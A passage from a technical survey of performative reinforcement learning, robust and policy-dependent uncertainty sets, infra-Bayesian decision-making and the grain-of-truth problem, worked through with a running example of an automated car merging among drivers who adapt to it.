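*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theorem to problems in which rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in $D$ known features of each state and action. Its condition on $\lambda$ is much less strict, requiring only $\lambda>0.09$ for the one-state merge with one feature per action. But the kernel's sensitivity must stay below a fixed limit, however large the penalty. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and features that preserve distances between occupancy measures, that limit is about 0.0018.

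The extension is meant for very large state spaces, but it assumes that the features distinguish every pair of possible occupancy measures, so the number of features must grow with the number of states. With $A$ actions and $S$ states that every policy reaches, policies have $S(A-1)$ free parameters, so the number of features $D$ must be at least $S(A-1)$, which equals the number of states when there are only two actions.

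### Drivers who adapt gradually

We have assumed so far that drivers finish adapting before each retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) instead models each environment as depending on both the previous environment and the deployed policy. If the policy stays the same, the environment converges to a limit. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the limit environment it produces.

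Suppose $q$ moves a tenth of the way towards $0.2+0.4\theta$ each month. If the designers retrain monthly without a penalty, $q$ soon hovers between 0.39 and 0.41, and the car alternates between waiting and the detour but earns about 0.6 throughout. If they wait for drivers to settle before each retraining, $q$ swings between 0.2 and 0.6 again. Waiting longer between retrainings therefore doesn't stop the cycle by itself, and can even restore it.

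With a large enough penalty, waiting longer between retrainings reduces the number needed. Rank and colleagues compare retraining after every round with delayed retraining, which keeps each policy for $k$ rounds and learns from the last. For two states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and an environment that keeps up to 90% of any earlier difference from one round to the next, their bounds for an accuracy of 0.01 are 153 retrainings without delay and 8 with it. These figures assume that the policy's influence per round is 0.05 and that the environment never moves by more than 0.1 in a round. However, each of the 8 policies has to run for 51 rounds, so delayed retraining takes 408 rounds in all. Delayed retraining also allows a weaker penalty when each round's response to the policy is small.

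Delayed retraining discards the data from all but the last round. Rank and colleagues' third method, mixed delayed retraining, uses every round but takes $v$ times as many samples from each round as from the one before. With $v=1.1$ and three rounds, only 37% of the data comes from the last round. In a similar grid world, policies settled fastest under this method, both when the second agent moved halfway to its new response each round and when it moved 15% of the way. They measured settling by how close each policy was to the average of the last ten policies in the same run, so a policy that settled quickly could still perform poorly.

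### Randomising over successive policies

If the environment responds too strongly for the contraction argument to hold, a single stable policy may not exist or may be very hard to find. Farina and Perdomo's *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that finding one is PPAD-complete above the threshold, even for well-behaved losses and responses. No efficient algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems, which include finding Nash equilibria.

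Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by drawing a model at random from those that a no-regret algorithm has produced. Such an algorithm eventually does as well, on average, as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. The resulting mixture is almost automatically stable, because stability is defined by the same comparison. The proof holds however the environment responds, even if the response jumps suddenly. They give a real example from Wisconsin, where a pupil's likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted score below which schools offer help.

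The choice of algorithm affects how much the agent earns. Drawing "always wait" or "always detour" with equal probability for each deployment is not stable, because drivers respond to the policy drawn. This mixture earns 0.5, while always taking the detour in the same environments would earn 0.6. A no-regret learner that takes small enough steps stays near $\theta=0.5$ and earns about 0.6. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that, under the original conditions on curvature and sensitivity, a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model.

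Changing kernels make full stability harder to reach in reinforcement learning. Mandal assumes that every kernel the agent's policies can induce lies within a distance $\epsilon_P$ of some reference kernel. This is containment applied to responses, and it allows jumps inside the set. His algorithm approaches full stability up to a remaining gap of at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

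With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon_P=0.01$, this is 9, out of a maximum return of 10. He also proves that a gap of order $\epsilon_P$ can be unavoidable, but only when data are limited. With 20 actions and the same $\epsilon_P$, the proof covers up to about 8,300 recorded runs. In his example where no mixture is fully stable, the gap is only of order $\epsilon_P^2$, but no amount of data removes it.

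### Methods that aim for the optimal policy

Retraining can converge to a stable but poor policy. Suppose that drivers are instead more courteous to a car that waits often, so that $q=0.6-0.5\theta$. If the car always takes the detour, it earns 0.6, while waiting would earn 0.4, so retraining selects the detour again each time. If the car always waited, it would earn 0.9. Both policies are stable, and a designer who starts with the detour never collects the data that would show that always waiting is better.

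Chen and Huang's October 2025 method differs from repeated retraining by comparing nearby policies, each in the environment it produces. In the original merge example, a car at the stable $\theta=0.5$ would try 0.55 and 0.45, earning 0.589 and 0.609. The estimated slope is $(0.589-0.609)/0.1=-0.2$, so the car should wait less. Repeating this leads to the optimum, $\theta=0.25$.

For problems with many states, the method perturbs the policy in random directions, estimates the slopes, and moves part of the way towards the policy that is best according to their average. The convergence proof requires that rewards and kernels change smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits every state sufficiently often.

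The proof also needs the reward for randomness to outweigh the environment's response, and a reward that large can remove most of the benefit. For the one-state merge, the weight must be at least 16, and at that weight the best policy for the modified reward is to wait at 49.7% of merges. The car would earn 0.6006, barely more than at the stable policy. The merge doesn't need the extra reward, because its average reward already has a single peak, but a designer would have to know that in advance.

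The method also needs many deployments. Coming within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ policy evaluations, or 10,000 for $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If drivers took a month to adapt to each policy, 10,000 evaluations would take more than 800 years. The method is therefore more practical in a simulator that models the environment's response, or where people adapt within minutes.

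A designer who knows the sensitivity needs far fewer deployments. At $\theta=0.5$, where waiting and the detour earn the same, she subtracts $0.4\theta=0.2$ for the extra cut-ins and gets the same slope of $-0.2$ from a single deployment. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for populations that adapt gradually. Each update combines a term for the current data with a term for the decision's long-run effect on the population. The paper shows that the designer can use the current population in place of the settled one and still approach a point where the long-run slope is zero.

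*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) does the same for reinforcement learning. Ordinary policy gradient methods make an action more likely if it led to better results than average. The new method adds one term for how the policy changes rewards and another for how it changes next-state probabilities. In a grid world, it reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 rounds, while Mandal and colleagues' retraining method stayed near 0 and mixed delayed retraining improved little. The new method's policy was still changing at the end, whereas the repeatedly retrained policy had almost stopped changing.

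The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. Even in the most favourable case that Basu and colleagues analyse, the bound still allows a gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between $-1$ and 1, the gap is about 10, while all returns lie between $-10$ and 10. The method also needs a model of how the environment depends on the policy. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) has one because it applies the method to simulated loan applicants and calculates how each lending decision affects their later circumstances. Pollatos and colleagues (2025) address a different weakness, corrupted data, but their method still aims for a stable policy, as Chen and Huang note.

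### Variation that the learner causes

If the environment responds to the policy, the agent's own updates add to the total variation $B$, by an amount that the sensitivity limits. Let $P_t^{\pi}$ be the kernel at time $t$ once the environment has responded to $\pi$. When the agent moves from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$, the change in the kernel splits into two parts:

$$P_{t+1}^{\pi_{t+1}}-P_t^{\pi_t}=\underbrace{\big(P_{t+1}^{\pi_{t+1}}-P_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\big)}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\big(P_t^{\pi_{t+1}}-P_t^{\pi_t}\big)}_{\text{response}}$$

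By the definition of sensitivity, the response is at most the sensitivity times the change in policy. The same holds for rewards. Adding up all the updates gives

$$B\ \le\ B_{\text{drift}}+L\sum_t\|\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t\|$$

where $L$ is the combined sensitivity of rewards and kernel. The learner cannot control $B_{\text{drift}}$, but it controls the sum.

At the merge, changing $\theta$ by 1 moves $q$ by 0.4 and uses 1.2 units of the budget. The car that alternates between always waiting and always taking the detour uses 1.2 units at every retraining, so $B$ grows in proportion to the number of retrainings even if traffic never drifts. With the penalty at $\lambda=0.04$, the changes in $\theta$ halve each time and add up to 1.5, so the car uses no more than 1.8 units however many times it retrains. If drivers adapt gradually, each update causes no more total variation, but the variation is spread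 over a longer period.

A designer can use the same bound to limit the speed of change. If she never changes $\theta$ by more than 0.05 a month, the response raises $q$ by at most 0.02 a month. Added to the drift limit of 0.05, this gives 0.07, so an interval that widens by 0.07 a month covers both drift and response. Limiting her changes this way prevents the sudden jump after a software update that exceeded the earlier speed limit, but it also makes the agent slower to adapt when the traffic itself changes.

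The bound requires a sensitivity that holds for untried policies, but for some responses no such sensitivity exists. If 40% of drivers start cutting in as soon as $\theta$ passes 0.5, an update from 0.49 to 0.51 raises $q$ by 0.4. Smaller updates make the agent cross such a threshold less often, but they don't reduce how much the environment changes when it does.

### Dynamic regret and policy regret

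Even if the learner keeps $B$ small, low dynamic regret is the wrong target when the environment responds. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for each environment it actually met. Policy regret compares it with what another policy would have earned in the environments that policy would have induced. If drivers adapt immediately and there is no drift, policy regret over $T$ merges is

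$$T\max_{\pi}\bar r(\pi)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

where $\bar r(\pi)$ is the average reward per merge once drivers have responded to $\pi$. For the original merge, the maximum is 0.625. The table gives averages per merge.

| Behaviour | Reward | Dynamic regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between always waiting and always detouring | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Always takes the detour | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
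| Waits at half its merges (stable) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Waits at a quarter of its merges (optimal) | 0.625 | 0.075 | 0 |

The optimal car has some dynamic regret at every merge, because always waiting would earn 0.7 if $q$ stayed at 0.3, while the stable car has none. An algorithm that minimises dynamic regret would therefore move the car away from its best policy. Farina and Perdomo's no-regret guarantee has the same limitation. Mandal says that the alternative policy in his own definition of stability "does not receive its own performative effect".

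Policy regret is much harder to estimate than dynamic regret, which the designers can measure knowing only the environments the car has met. To measure policy regret, they must either predict how drivers would respond to other policies or deploy those policies and wait. Even deployment fails if drivers who have learned to cut in never lose the habit, because once the car has waited at every merge, the designers can no longer find out what $q$ would have been if it had waited at a quarter of them from the start.

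## Uncertainty sets that depend on the policy

Designers who expect drivers to respond to the car could plan against a single set that contains the response to every policy. Such a set tends to be wide, and it makes the car prepare for responses to policies that it isn't following. The alternative is to give each policy its own uncertainty set, centred on the estimated response to that policy. The agent then solves

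$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U(\pi)}R(\pi,P),\qquad \mathcal U(\pi)=\{P:\ d(P,\hat P(\pi))\le w\}$$

where $\hat P(\pi)$ is the kernel that the designers expect once people have responded to $\pi$, $d$ is a measure of distance and $w$ is the margin of error. In the standard robust problem, as Grand-Clément sets it out, nature chooses from the same set whatever the policy. Here the choice of policy also determines nature's options.

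Containment now requires only that the real response to the deployed policy lies in that policy's own set. If a fixed set contains $\mathcal U(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, the policy-dependent sets give a floor at least as high as the fixed set does.

The gain from letting the set depend on the policy can be large. For the courteous drivers, $q=0.6-0.5\theta$ when the car waits at a share $\theta$ of merges. Suppose this estimate is accurate to within 0.1. A fixed set that covers every response runs from 0 to 0.7, so waiting guarantees only 0.3, and the car takes the detour and earns 0.6. With policy-dependent sets, $q$ is between 0 and 0.2 for a car that always waits, which guarantees it 0.8.

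Operations researchers used uncertainty sets that depend on the decision before machine-learning researchers did. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) reformulates several common types of uncertainty set so that they change with the decision. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024), Jia, Wang and colleagues give the example of an airline whose passengers change their habits when it changes its prices. They report that the general problem is NP-complete and that the usual solution methods rely on slow integer programming.

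### The merge with a moving set

For the original drivers, $q=0.2+0.4\theta$. If the designers trust this estimate to within $w$, the worst-case average reward per merge is

$$0.6+(0.2-w)\,\theta-0.4\,\theta^2$$

The margin acts as a penalty of $w$ on every merge at which the car waits. A robust performatively optimal policy maximises this expression. A robust performatively stable policy has the best worst case over the uncertainty set that its own deployment produces. For the car's policy to be stable, waiting and the detour must have the same worst case, so the upper end of the interval must equal 0.4, which gives $\theta=(0.2-w)/0.4$.

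| Margin $w$ | Stable waiting rate | Reward if the estimate is right | Floor | Robust optimal waiting rate | Reward if the estimate is right | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.619 | 0.6 | 0.188 | 0.623 | 0.614 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With $w=0.1$, the stable car waits at a quarter of its merges, which is the performatively optimal rate. The two rates match only because 0.1 is half of 0.2, the amount by which waiting beats the detour before drivers respond. If the detour earned 0.7, the optimal rate would be 12.5%, but the stable car with the same margin would never wait.

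Caution helps here because it discourages waiting, and the car was waiting too often. Caution can do harm when drivers are courteous. Suppose the car currently waits at half its merges, so $q=0.35$. A designer who retrains without a margin makes the car always wait, and it then earns 0.9. A designer with a margin of 0.1 plans for $q=0.45$ and chooses the detour. Drivers then become less courteous, and the car stays on the detour, earning 0.6.

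The margin alone does not make retraining converge either. With $w=0.1$ and the original drivers, a car that always takes the detour faces a worst case of $q=0.3$, so its next version always waits. The worst case is then 0.7, and the version after that takes the detour again. The car averages 0.5, as it did without a margin. The cycle stops only when $w$ reaches 0.2, because the car then never prefers to wait.

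### Planning with an estimated response map

To use the full objective, designers need to predict the response to policies they have not tried. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, study this problem for predictive models. They start from an estimated response map, a function that gives the data distribution each model would produce. They consider every map within a Kullback–Leibler radius $\rho$ of the estimate at every model, and choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss. They don't require the response to be smooth, but the set excludes any outcome that has zero probability under the estimated response.

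Their first result is the containment inequality, with losses in place of rewards. If losses never exceed $B$ in size, their proofs also show that when the true distribution is outside the set, the true loss exceeds the guaranteed one by at most $\sqrt2\,B\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the divergence of the true distribution from the closest member of the set. A simpler version of this bound holds for the merge. If $q$ is above the interval by $x$, a car that waits at a share $\theta$ of merges falls below its floor by at most $\theta x$.

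Xue and Sun also bound the robust model's shortfall from the best model by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\rho$, on the condition that the set contains the true response to the model they choose. That condition is enough for the floor, but near-optimality also requires the set to contain the true response to the best model, which the designers may never deploy. Suppose drivers behave as estimated while the car waits at up to half its merges, but become courteous, with $q=0.1$, to a car that always waits. With $w=0.1$, the robust car waits at 12.5% of merges. Its set contains the drivers' true response to this policy, yet it earns 0.62 when it could earn 0.9, and a smaller margin hardly narrows the gap.

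In the main experiment, a lender predicts who will default, and applicants change three of nine features to get a better score. The lender assumes that applicants respond with strength 0.5, but the true strength may be anywhere in a range around that value. Increasing the radius of the uncertainty set made the loss more even across the range. When the range was wide, it also lowered the worst loss, up to a point beyond which the extra caution did harm.

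In a second experiment, the lender had observed how applicants respond to changes in the weights of only two features, and wrongly assumed that applicants could not alter the other seven. Robust models had a lower worst-case loss than the ordinary model when the error was moderate or large, but a higher loss when there was no error.

### Retraining against the latest response

Jia and colleagues retrain repeatedly, so they don't have to predict how the environment will respond to a model. In each round they deploy a model, measure the data it produces, build an uncertainty set around those data, and find the model with the best worst-case performance over that set. The procedure aims for a robust stable model.

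They assume that the measured distribution has bounded sensitivity $\varepsilon$, and that the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a convex penalty. The margin can then help retraining converge, because the penalty may add curvature. The earlier condition $\varepsilon\beta/m<1$ becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{m+r}<1$$

where $r$ is the curvature of the penalty. Jia and colleagues also prove that the stable model's worst-case loss exceeds the robust optimum by at most $2\varepsilon^2L^2/(m+r)$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

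The uncertainty set determines whether there is any extra curvature. In the leading case, the penalty is proportional to the squared size of the model's weights, because the adversary can add quadratic terms to the loss as well as shift the data. If it could only shift the data, the penalty would be proportional to the size of the weights, which grows linearly as the weights are scaled up. The charge $w\theta$ at the merge is also linear, which is why the margin did not stop the cycle there.

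On the same credit data, robust retraining converged faster than ordinary retraining, though it diverged when applicants responded too strongly. The researchers also trained both kinds of model on 200 people and tested them on about 3,600. The robust models did consistently better when applicants responded strongly, but had little advantage when responses were weak. Because the robust problem here is identical to the ordinary problem with a penalty added, the experiment can't show that considering worst-case responses has any benefit beyond that of choosing a good penalty.

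Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let the amount of caution vary with the model. They replace the cap on how far the adversary may move the data with a penalty of $\lambda(\theta)$ per unit of squared Wasserstein distance, where $\theta$ now stands for the model. Containment is then no longer strictly required, because the loss under any distribution is at most the penalised worst case plus $\lambda(\theta)$ times that distribution's squared distance from the data.

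Retraining provably converges to a unique robust stable model if sensitivity is low enough and the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved. Taking a single gradient step per round also converges under similar conditions. If each round finds the adversary's best move only approximately, both methods end up near the stable model. Part of the condition for full retraining concerns how the adversary's move changes with the model, so the condition can fail even if people don't respond to the model at all. The proofs also require $\lambda$ to be large enough to outweigh any upward curvature of the loss in the data, which for many losses limits how cautious the method can be.

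In Wang and colleagues' credit simulation, full retraining settled within 20 rounds at every sensitivity they tried, while the gradient version began to oscillate at the highest sensitivity. They also measured accuracy after applicants had responded. Ordinary training was most accurate when applicants did not respond, but the robust models were more accurate at every positive sensitivity tested.

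All three papers test their methods mainly on one credit dataset, with simulated applicants who shift their features in proportion to the model's weights. This response is smooth and has a known form, so the experiments provide no evidence about people who respond in unexpected ways.

### From predictions to sequences of decisions

None of these methods handles an agent whose actions lead from one state to another. Chen and Huang wrote in October 2025 that all earlier work on performative reinforcement learning used retraining to find stable policies. The closest step towards robustness is *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025). Its retraining method has an error proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ when an adversary corrupts a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data, for example with fake accounts on a recommendation system. The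 method protects against bad measurements of the current environment, but not against errors in predicting how that environment will respond to a new policy.

The floor also holds in sequential problems, because the containment inequality applies to kernels. For a given policy and a rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation with that policy's actions gives the worst-case value. Choosing the best policy is harder, because the usual method improves the action in one state while the sets in all other states stay fixed, and here changing the action in one state can change the sets in every state. Retraining avoids this problem by fixing the sets in each round.

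### Infra-Bayesianism

A more general approach is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that Bayesian guarantees require one of the agent's hypotheses to describe the world exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world precisely and leave others open. In one of her examples, about an infinite sequence of bits, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 contains every distribution in which this is true, whatever the distribution implies about the odd-numbered bits.

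The agent has a prior over such hypotheses. It takes the worst case within each one and averages the results, weighted by the prior. At the merge, it might assign probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that $q$ stays between 0.1 and 0.3, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that $q$ may be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. Waiting is then worth $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$, so the car waits. A robust agent with only the wider interval would value waiting at 0.3 and take the detour.

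Updating a set of distributions is more complicated than Bayesian learning, because an agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set may abandon a plan that it was right to make. Kosoy illustrates this with the counterfactual mugging problem. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it pays \$1,000,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns \$499,950 on average, but an agent that has seen heads and considers only what can still happen refuses to pay.

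Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by keeping account of the outcomes that did not happen. Their hypotheses consist of affine measures. Each one is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is a constant. The value of a reward function $f$ is the lowest value over the set $\Psi$ of such pairs:

$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,b)\in\Psi}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b\big)$$

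When the agent observes an event $L$, each pair changes to

$$\big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)f]\big)$$

where $L$ is 1 on histories in which the event happened and 0 on the rest. The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second adds the expected reward from the others to the constant. The agent then rescales the whole set. In the coin problem, after heads and before rescaling, paying contributes $-\$50$ and has a constant of \$500,000 from tails, while refusing has 0 for both. The agent therefore pays. If each hypothesis is a single distribution that doesn't depend on the policy, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

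For environments that predict the agent, Kosoy lets the predictor make any prediction but assigns infinite reward to histories in which the prediction proves false. The worst case then never includes a false prediction, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right. This fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. In one version of Newcomb's problem, for example, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects that the agent would leave the first on seeing the second full. If the predictor leaves the second box empty, the agent never sees it full, so that expectation is never tested. Adding a little random noise to the agent's actions solves the problem but slightly reduces its reward.

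### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built a working agent of this kind in May 2026. Their agent handles policy-dependence more directly, by letting the set of affine measures depend on the policy. For each policy $\pi$ in a list of candidates, it computes the worst case over the set $\Psi(\pi)$, then picks the policy whose worst case is best. This is the same objective as at the start of the section, with affine measures in place of kernels.

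In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 or nothing, and the other box always contains 1. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, always taking one box yields $10\alpha$ on average, and always taking both yields $11-10\alpha$. Taking one box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55, and the agent switched between the two policies at that point. But the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no uncertainty about either that would call for caution. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, as Bell and colleagues had suggested, not because it planned for the worst case.

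They tested caution separately, on bandit problems with two actions, or arms. In one problem, the reward probabilities could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over those ranges would do the same.

In another experiment, one arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the 70% arm occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated both risky and non-risky worlds as possible. The table shows the median regret over a run and the rate of catastrophic losses.

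| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution therefore helped a lot compared with using a badly wrong prior, but it had no advantage over a correct prior and hurt performance a lot in safe worlds. No experiment combined the two difficulties in an environment that responded to the agent's policy in an unknown way. The implementation also handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the length of the run.

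### The response map still needs a bound

With a policy-dependent set, the designers no longer have to contain the environment's kernel in one fixed set, but they have to specify in advance how far the response to each policy could be from their estimate. They still need a containment assumption, but it now applies to the response map instead of the kernel.

Some assumption about how the environment responds to the policy is unavoidable. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study a learner that sees only data from before deployment. If the response is linear and the learner knows its form and strength, it can learn whatever it could have learned in an environment that didn't respond. If it knows the response only to within intervals, an error proportional to their width remains no matter how much data it has. If the response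 can be arbitrary, learning is impossible.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) separates sampling error in a fitted response map from misspecification error, which arises when the designers did not consider the true map. The survey lists Xue and Sun's method as an answer to misspecification, but that method needs a radius. For choosing one without further data, Xue and Sun suggest making it large enough to be "robust to a prescribed set of distribution maps", which the designers have to supply. Infra-Bayesian learning also needs designers to supply hypotheses, although these can be much less specific. Kosoy's guarantees assume that the real world belongs to at least one of the agent's sets, but a set that leaves drivers' behaviour entirely open gives the car no reason to wait.

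Suppose the designers assume that $q=0.2+k\theta$ at the merge, with $k$ between 0.2 and 0.6. The robust optimal car waits at a sixth of its merges and has a floor of 0.617. But suppose 40% of drivers start cutting in as soon as the car waits at more than a tenth of its merges. Then $q=0.6$, and the car earns 0.567, which is less than both its floor and what it would earn from the detour. No value of $k$ in the assumed range describes these drivers. If the designers widen the range enough that $q$ could reach 1 for any car that ever waits, the car always takes the detour.

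## Why responses to an agent tend to fall outside its uncertainty set

Designers who plan for a gradual response and then meet drivers with a sharp threshold may simply have been unlucky. But there is an argument that they should expect this kind of error whenever people respond to an agent. It has five premises:

1. Designers build the uncertainty set from data gathered under other policies.
2. Optimisation selects a policy unlike those.
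3. People look for behaviour that the agent handles badly, so their responses are not random.
4. People can be as complex as the agent, so no tractable class of models contains them exactly.
5. Responses appear only when the agent operates at scale, after the pilot has ended.

If these premises hold, a response is more likely than ordinary drift to break containment.

### Data from other policies

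According to the Lucas critique, old data can mislead because people's past behaviour partly reflects the policy they faced at the time. Optimisation makes the problem worse. With the pilot's $q$ of 0.2, a car that waits at a share $\theta$ of merges seems to earn $0.6+0.2\theta$ per merge. If drivers respond according to $q=0.2+0.4\theta$, it actually earns $0.4\theta^2$ less. The planner chooses $\theta=1$, where this error is largest, and would do so even if waiting seemed better by only 0.01.

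Pessimism about unfamiliar actions does not prevent this mistake. The pilot recorded 185 merges where the car waited, so waiting is a familiar action even though always waiting is an unfamiliar policy.

If small changes of policy cause small responses, the designers could change the policy in stages. With a margin of 0.1 around the pilot's estimate, the set contains the real $q$ for every $\theta$ up to $0.1/0.4=0.25$. The designers could stay below that rate, let drivers adapt, measure $q$ again and draw a new set before going further. This doesn't work if many drivers share a threshold, because a small change of policy can then cause a large response.

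People also respond to what they know about a policy, and their knowledge can change while the policy stays the same. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a finding that drivers treated automated cars differently only when they could recognize the cars by sight. A new badge on the car could therefore raise $q$ without changing $\theta$. A bound on how strongly drivers respond to changes in $\theta$ would not cover that increase.

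### People who search for weaknesses

People responding to an agent can search for its weaknesses, whereas drift is not aimed at them. If an uncertainty set covers 95% of the ways the environment could change, a random change falls outside it one time in twenty. Someone who tries 50 independent changes has a 92% chance of finding at least one outside the set, and will keep using it if it benefits them. By the containment inequality, any change that pushes the agent's reward below its floor must lie outside the set, so an opponent who wants to do this is in effect searching for changes the designers left out.

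Weaknesses also seem to differ between agents. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 versions of one kind of learned attack on several defended agents. The 5% of attack settings that did the most damage to each defence overlapped little with those for the others. How people exploited the last version of an agent may therefore be a poor guide to how they will exploit the next. The evidence is indirect, because the paper compared the settings used to train the attacks and not the attackers' behaviour.

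However, most people who meet an agent are not its opponents. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), about half the drivers in a merging experiment sped up to get ahead, and the rest kept a larger distance. Some found the automated vehicles aggressive rather than timid.

But people can exploit an agent without being hostile to it. A driver who cuts in wants to save a few seconds, and the car's loss is a side effect. Even if drivers respond in different ways, $q$ can still rise, because cautious drivers who never cut in before cannot offset the bold ones by doing it less.

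### The grain-of-truth problem

Aryal and colleagues argue that no tractable set of hypotheses can completely describe the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Game theorists call a precise version of this difficulty the grain-of-truth problem.

Suppose several players repeat a game forever. Each knows his own payoffs and has beliefs about the others' strategies. Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution over the course of play, and $\mu_i$ the distribution that player $i$ expects. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, require that

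$$\mu(E)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \mu_i(E)>0\qquad\text{for every event }E$$

A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If every player's prior meets this condition and all players choose their best replies, they learn to predict one another, and play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

The condition is hard to meet because each player chooses a best reply to its beliefs about other players, who are reasoning in the same way. The class of strategies they consider must therefore contain the best replies to beliefs about that class. One small class meets this requirement in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A player using a strategy from this class cooperates until a set date, or until the other player defects, and then defects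 forever. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer meets the requirement, because the best reply may then lie outside the class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a much larger class. Its strategies are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Programs can ask about themselves. If $\lambda(1)$ and $\lambda(0)$ are the probabilities that the program outputs 1 and 0, the oracle must satisfy

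$$\lambda(1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{yes},\qquad \lambda(0)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{no}$$

and may answer at random in all other cases. Consider a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore says yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs each number half the time, and both rules hold.

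The resulting class contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. Leike and colleagues also prove that players approach a Nash equilibrium when they use a form of posterior sampling, even if they don't know the game they are playing.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. For one such oracle, a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers, but it cannot determine how close they are. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. They also concede that a critical assumption, that all players consult the same oracle, is hard to justify. So the result shows that a suitable class exists but gives designers no practical way to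 use it.

A robust agent may not need an exact model, though. A driver's reasoning can be as complex as the car's, but at the merge it affects the car only through $q$. The interval from 0 to 1 contains every possible value of $q$, although a car that uses this interval always takes the detour. Complexity therefore makes a narrow uncertainty set harder to justify, but it does not by itself put a response outside the set.

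### Predicting people from their incentives

Designers can't always use incentives to justify a narrower uncertainty set. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that predicting the behavior of rational people can fail when they are unsure of each other's preferences. So even if drivers are rational and want to save time, designers may not be able to predict their response without modelling all their reasoning.

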